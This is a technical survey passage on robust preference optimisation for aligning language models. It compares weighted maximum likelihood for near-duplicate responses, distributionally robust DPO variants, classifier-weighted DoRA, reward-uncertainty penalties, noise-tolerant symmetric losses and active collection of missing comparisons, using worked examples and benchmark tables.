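Procaccia and colleagues use weights to deal with near-duplicates, or clones, which shift Bradley–Terry rewards by changing the mix of opponents. Suppose a dataset contains two wordings of response 1, two of response 2 and one of response 3, all equally common. The responses' shares are then 40%, 40% and 20%, and response 1 ranks first. Adding a second wording of response 3 makes the shares equal and puts response 2 first, although it adds no information about people's preferences.

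To limit such changes, the *weighted maximum likelihood* method of Procaccia and colleagues gives each response y a weight w(y) and minimises

$$-\sum_{y,\,y'} w(y)\,w(y')\,P(y \succ y')\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2,$$

where P is the win rate in the data and the last term keeps the rewards finite. To find the weights, they represent each response as a point in a space of possible responses. A response's weight is the share of that space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset.

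They illustrate this with a square that has responses at three corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. A near-clone of the third response, added at (0.9, 1), takes over most of the area around (1, 1). The clone has a weight of 0.395 and the original has 0.025, for a total of 0.42, while the other two weights fall to 0.34 and 0.24. The clone still adds some influence to its side of the square, but this gain shrinks to zero as the clone approaches the original.

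Procaccia and colleagues prove that the method satisfies their robustness condition for near-duplicates if each annotator's reward changes at most in proportion to the distance between responses. They also assume that the data contain every pair of responses at its true win rate. The theorem only limits how much rewards change, so adding a near-duplicate can still reverse the order of two responses whose rewards are nearly equal.

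The weighted rewards follow a weighted Borda score, with the weights acting as a chosen sampling distribution. Procaccia and colleagues interpret the method as approximating the fit to all possible responses, spread evenly over the space. In the running example, if the three responses occupy equal regions, response 2 ranks first before and after the duplication. If response 3 occupies less than a quarter of the space, response 1 ranks first both times. The ranking is therefore stable under duplication, but it depends on the measure of distance and the boundaries of the space.

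It is hard to choose a measure of distance between texts. Schaeffer and colleagues found that embeddings sometimes place different ideas close together. Two opposing answers that share most of their words could also split one weight, which would be undesirable to someone who cares about the difference between them.

In their experiment, Procaccia and colleagues used the prompt "Describe Paris" and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance differently. With the extra clones, the standard method gave its highest average reward to descriptions of art instead of romance. The weighted method's rewards stayed stable, including with other choices of the space. Each response appeared in only one comparison, so the weighted method worked here even though the theorem's conditions were not met. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary descriptions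 of Paris may not divide so neatly into topics, and that the experiment does not show how common the problem is.

### Training on the worst nearby dataset

Someone who cannot name the right frequencies can try to prepare for many of them. *Distributionally robust optimisation* trains on the least favourable distribution within some distance ρ of the data:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q:\;\text{dist}(Q,\,\hat D)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;z)\big],$$

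where D̂ is the training data, z is a record and ℓ is a loss such as DPO's. The distributions that Q can range over form the *uncertainty set*. A larger ρ protects against larger shifts and makes training more cautious.

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, developed versions of DPO for two kinds of distance. KLDPO uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Its training weights are proportional to

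$$\exp\big((\ell_i - \bar\ell)/\tau\big),$$

where ℓ_i is the loss on record i, the bar denotes the average and a smaller τ means more concentrated weights. At τ = 1, a record whose loss is 0.9 higher than another's gets about 2.5 times the weight. At τ = 0.1, it gets about 8,100 times the weight. The set contains only reweighted versions of the existing records, so it can never include a comparison that is missing from the data.

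WDPO uses the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into another. It allows a record to shift to a similar one that nobody collected, so the set does reach a little beyond the data. Finding the worst such distribution is impractical for a language model, and Xu and colleagues replace the search with a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WDPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \rho_0\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big\|\nabla_z \ell(\theta;z_i)\big\|^2}.$$

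The gradient measures how quickly the loss changes when a record changes slightly, so training favours models whose loss does not depend on small details.

Xu and colleagues prove that both estimates converge as data accumulate, if every distribution in the set covers all the features on which responses differ. The guaranteed error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. DPO would need four times as much, because its guaranteed error shrinks with the square root. They leave open whether a better analysis could close this gap. The estimates also converge to the best policy for the worst case, which generally differs from the policy that fits the population's preferences.

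In one experiment, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small older model, on preferences that mixed two goals, expressing fear and expressing anger, with most of the weight on fear. They then evaluated it on mixtures with more weight on anger. DPO did best near the training mixture and got worse as the mixture shifted, while WDPO and KLDPO stayed steady. This is direct evidence that WDPO and KLDPO are stable under a controlled shift in preferences, although the task is far simpler than general chat.

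They also trained Llama models on responses scored by a reward model and tested them on general benchmarks. The eight-billion-parameter model scored 0.62 on following instructions after DPO and 0.75 after KLDPO with τ = 0.01. KLDPO also scored higher than DPO on difficult mathematics (0.22 versus 0.03), but lower on multistep reasoning (0.36 versus 0.44). The one-billion-parameter model scored 0.08 in mathematics after DPO, more than the larger model's 0.03, so DPO had probably damaged the larger model. KLDPO may have helped mainly by avoiding that damage.

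### Shifts in prompts

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, aim to train models that keep working when users ask different kinds of questions from those in the training data. Their uncertainty set uses *total variation*, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. Within each batch, the worst case moves a share ρ of the total weight from the records with the lowest loss to the record with the highest. In a batch of ten at ρ = 0.2, the two records with the lowest loss lose all their weight, and the one with the highest loss counts three times as much as before.

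Mandal and colleagues apply this weighting to reward models and to DPO. They also apply it to the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF, where the model writes new responses and the prompts with the lowest reward minus the penalty get more weight. They trained Gemma-2B on 400,000 items from the Unified-Feedback dataset. The table gives accuracy on held-out Unified-Feedback data and on three outside tests.

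| Radius ρ | Reward model on RewardBench | DPO on Unified-Feedback | DPO on HHH Alignment | DPO on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 72.3% | 60.9% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 61.7% | 69.0% | 62.5% |
| 0.4 | 61.0% | 62.2% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| 0.8 | 54.1% | 64.4% | 70.6% | 63.5% |
| 1.0 | 46.4% | 64.5% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

The reward model's best average improvement is 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error. It gained 4.6 points on reasoning at ρ = 0.2 but lost 2.5 on difficult chat questions. At ρ = 1, the model trains only on the hardest record in each batch, and accuracy falls below chance. In a single run of the reinforcement-learning version, average accuracy rose from 48.7% to 52.3% at ρ = 0.1.

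Robust DPO clearly improved the model's performance on MT-Bench, but the gain was at least as large on held-out data from the training collection, where there was no distribution shift. Giving hard records more weight may simply be a better way to train this model, with or without a shift. Mandal and colleagues say they do not know why the method helps with reasoning.

### Weights from a classifier

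A set that covers every nearby distribution includes many that nobody expects. Zhu and colleagues therefore try to steer the worst case towards a trusted distribution of responses. Their method, DoRA, trains classifiers to tell trusted responses from those of other sources. If a classifier gives a response a probability c of being trusted, c/(1 − c) estimates how much more common the response is in the trusted source, after an adjustment for the sizes of the two sources. DoRA combines these ratios into a weight h for each record and minimises

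$$\lambda \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\,h_i\,\ell_i/\lambda}\right).$$

This is worst-case training with a Kullback–Leibler set, except that a record needs both a high loss and a high h to receive a large weight. A mislabelled record that differs from the trusted data can therefore no longer dominate training. Zhu and colleagues also cap h at the number of responses per prompt, because the ratio grows without bound as c approaches one.

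In the experiments, however, the trusted responses were the winners in the dataset and the others were the losers. If the two lists are equally long, a perfect classifier's odds that a response y is trusted are B(y)/(1 − B(y)), where B is the Borda score. In the running example under equal sampling, these odds are 1.3, 1.5 and 0.5 for the three responses, and they change with μ. The weights steer training towards the responses that won in the data, so they reproduce its skew. Correcting the skew would require trusted responses from outside the dataset.

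On the HH-RLHF data, adding DoRA to DPO raised the win rate of a Llama model from 72.9% to 75.4% and lowered its loss rate from 23.7% to 20.9%. With a Mistral model, the win rate rose only from 74.8% to 75.4%. Robust DPO, which corrects for randomly flipped labels, reached 77.8% with the Mistral model and had the lowest loss rate, although Zhu and colleagues say DoRA had the lowest loss rates.

### Uncertainty about each response

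Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, put the uncertainty in the rewards instead of the data. They allow the true reward of each response to differ from its estimate by up to κ(y), and optimise for the lowest rewards in that range. The resulting policy is

$$\pi_{\text{robust}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{\hat r(y)-\kappa(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

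This is DPO's policy multiplied by exp(−κ(y)/β), so a developer can apply it to a finished model without further training.

Ahmed and colleagues set κ by treating responses as points in a network, with the number of comparisons between two responses as the strength of their link. A response with weak links gets a larger κ. In the running example, the 45/45/10 sample makes the penalty on response 3 about 1.45 times the penalty on each of the others, while the 10/10/80 sample makes the penalties on responses 1 and 2 each about 1.43 times the penalty on response 3. The method therefore favours the responses that are most common in the dataset, which is sensible caution when data are scarce. As data accumulate, all the penalties shrink to zero and the policy approaches DPO's optimum, with the same dependence on μ.

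The guarantee assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and a chain of comparisons linking any two responses. The second condition is essential because the formula for κ gives a penalty of zero to a response that was never compared with another. Preference data for language models rarely meet this condition, since most responses appear in only one comparison.

In a simulated grid with safe and risky moves and very uneven comparisons, the robust policy earned an average return of 0.609, against 0.570 for DPO, and broke the safety constraints 73% less often. The language model test is much less informative. Ahmed and colleagues replaced the network formula with a score for how ambiguous each prompt was, and accuracy on HH-RLHF stayed at 0.58, with a confidence interval of 0.48 to 0.67, so even the starting model may have been no better than chance.

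### What worst-case training returns

Two responses and unlimited data are enough to show that a worst-case guarantee differs from recovery. There is no skew in this case, and Bradley–Terry fits perfectly. Suppose a share P of people, more than half, prefer the first response. The votes for the second response have the higher loss, so the worst distribution contains more of them. With a total-variation set, the fitted probability falls from P to P − ρ, or to one half if that is higher. With KLDPO's weights, computed over the whole dataset, the fitted odds are

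$$\left(\frac{P}{1-P}\right)^{\tau/(1+\tau)}.$$

| Training | Fitted probability when P = 0.9 | Fitted probability when P = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Total variation, ρ = 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Kullback–Leibler, τ = 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Kullback–Leibler, τ = 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Kullback–Leibler, τ = 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Xu and colleagues used values of τ between 0.005 and 0.1 for the benchmark tests. Training stops long before the optimum and computes weights in batches, so their models' preferences need not be this even, but the objective still pulls every preference towards an even split.

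For a Bradley–Terry table, KLDPO shrinks every score gap by a factor of τ/(1 + τ), so anyone who knew τ could undo the shrinkage. At τ = 1, its population optimum is the one DPO would reach with β doubled, whatever the sampling. In the running example, knowing τ is not enough, because the ranking itself depends on the sampling. At τ = 1, KLDPO ranks response 2 first under equal sampling and response 1 first with the 45/45/10 sample, as DPO does.

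A different set would remove the dependence on μ. Suppose the set contains every mixture of the three pairs but leaves the votes within each pair unchanged. The fit then minimizes the highest average loss on any pair, so how often people compared each pair no longer matters. The solution predicts that response 1 beats response 2 with probability 0.59 and response 3 with probability 0.61, both very close to the truth. But it gives response 2 only a 0.51 chance of beating response 3, when the true probability is 0.90. Pairs with evenly split votes have a high loss under any model, so the worst-case fit keeps their loss from rising further at the expense of accuracy on the pair where people agree most.

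*Group Robust Preference Optimization*, which Ramesh and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies worst-case training to groups of people. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the method computes a separate DPO loss for each group's data and trains on the least favourable weighting of those losses. In the earlier population, 90% of one group and 30% of another equally large group prefer y₁. The two groups' losses are equal when the model predicts 0.5, and moving the prediction either way raises one of them, so the method returns 0.5 whether the first group supplied half the annotators or a fifth. That is closer to the population's 0.6 than the skewed sample's 0.42, but weighting the votes by the groups' true sizes would recover 0.6 exactly.

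Xu and colleagues point out that their methods need no group labels. Without labels, the uncertainty set has to be wide enough to include the true value. A total-variation set around the observed 0.42 needs a radius of 0.18 to include 0.6, so it also extends down to 0.24. The data give no reason to prefer either end, so the worst-case fit predicts 0.5. This prediction is defensible given that much uncertainty, particularly where a confident mistake would have serious consequences, but the developer can't learn from it which response most people prefer.

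### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

The worst cases discussed so far concern which records the data contain. In *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) instead keep the prompts and responses fixed and treat the recorded ranking as uncertain. Their loss gives a weight of 1 − ρ to the recorded ranking and ρ to the worst possible one. K responses have K! possible rankings, but they prove that the worst is always the reverse of the model's current ranking, so a single sort finds it. In their experiments, the method largely preserved performance with clean labels and helped most when errors affected the top of the ranking. It also flattens preferences. For two responses at ρ = 0.1, its optimum turns a 90:10 split into 81:19.

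Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, avoid the worst case altogether. They replace DPO's logistic loss with a *symmetric loss*, for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals a constant K at every score gap z. An example is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z). If each label has a chance ε of being wrong, the average loss R becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)R + \varepsilon(K-R) = (1-2\varepsilon)R + \varepsilon K.$$

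As long as ε is below one half, any model that minimises the loss on clean labels also minimises it on noisy ones, so training doesn't require knowing the exact value of ε. The logistic loss lacks this property, which is why label errors shrink DPO's gaps.

The drawback is that the scores no longer reflect the size of the majority. The average sigmoid loss keeps falling as the score gap widens, whether the split is 60:40 or 90:10, so the optimum gives the popular response a probability close to one. Nishimori and colleagues guarantee only that the scores rank the responses correctly, which they show is enough to improve on the reference policy. In the running example, the sigmoid loss is lowest when the order is 1, 2, 3 with very wide gaps. This order agrees with the majority on every pair, so it is optimal for any μ with full support. Minimizing the loss therefore finds the Condorcet winner,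 which DPO may miss. However, training is less certain to reach the optimum than with DPO, because the sigmoid loss is nearly flat where the model strongly prefers the wrong response.

The result about order covers a broad class of losses called classification-calibrated losses. The logistic loss, which DPO uses, normally belongs to this class, yet DPO ranks response 2 first under equal sampling. For losses of that kind, the result seems to need an assumption closer to Bradley–Terry.

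Nishimori and colleagues also consider errors that are more common in one direction, such as a habit of choosing whichever response comes first. If the order of the responses is random, these errors average out and act like symmetric ones. In their motivating example, however, an annotator favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's regardless of quality. This error favours the same response in either position, so random ordering does not cancel it. If 60% of people prefer y₁ but 30% of their votes are recorded as votes for y₂, with no errors the other way, y₁ gets 42% of the recorded votes. A symmetric loss then ranks y₂ first.

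### Asking for the missing comparisons

Changing the weights or the loss cannot supply missing comparisons, so some developers will need to collect more data. In the running example without comparisons of responses 1 and 3, consistent rankings only limit the preference probability for that pair to between 0.5 and 1. A hundred new votes on the pair would estimate this probability with a standard error of about five percentage points. Collecting those votes by drawing pairs from the 45/45/10 distribution would take about 1,100 comparisons, because only 9% would be between responses 1 and 3.

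Liu and colleagues automate the choice with an algorithm that tracks how much the existing comparisons reveal about each combination of the responses' features. It then selects the comparison that adds the most information where the data are weakest. Suppose each response has its own feature, and the dataset compares response 1 with 2 and response 2 with 3 equally often. The data are then weakest on the difference between responses 1 and 3, so the algorithm selects that missing comparison.

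They tested the method on synthetic data and on summaries of Reddit posts, starting with 20% of the data and adding 500 requested comparisons. They measured how far the value of the chosen responses fell short of the best available. The shortfall was 58% smaller than when the extra comparisons were chosen at random, and 88% smaller than with a method that used only requested comparisons.

Liu and colleagues assume that each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. A Bradley–Terry fit would average the new votes on responses 1 and 3 with everything else, and its ranking would still depend on how many votes the developer requested. A developer who stores each pair's win rate separately avoids this, and would also notice that the win rate in the new votes is 0.6, whereas the chain of old comparisons implied 0.93. The developer at least knows the frequencies of the new pairs, having chosen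 them. The new annotators must also represent the same population as the old ones, which is hard to arrange for a public dataset whose annotators are anonymous.
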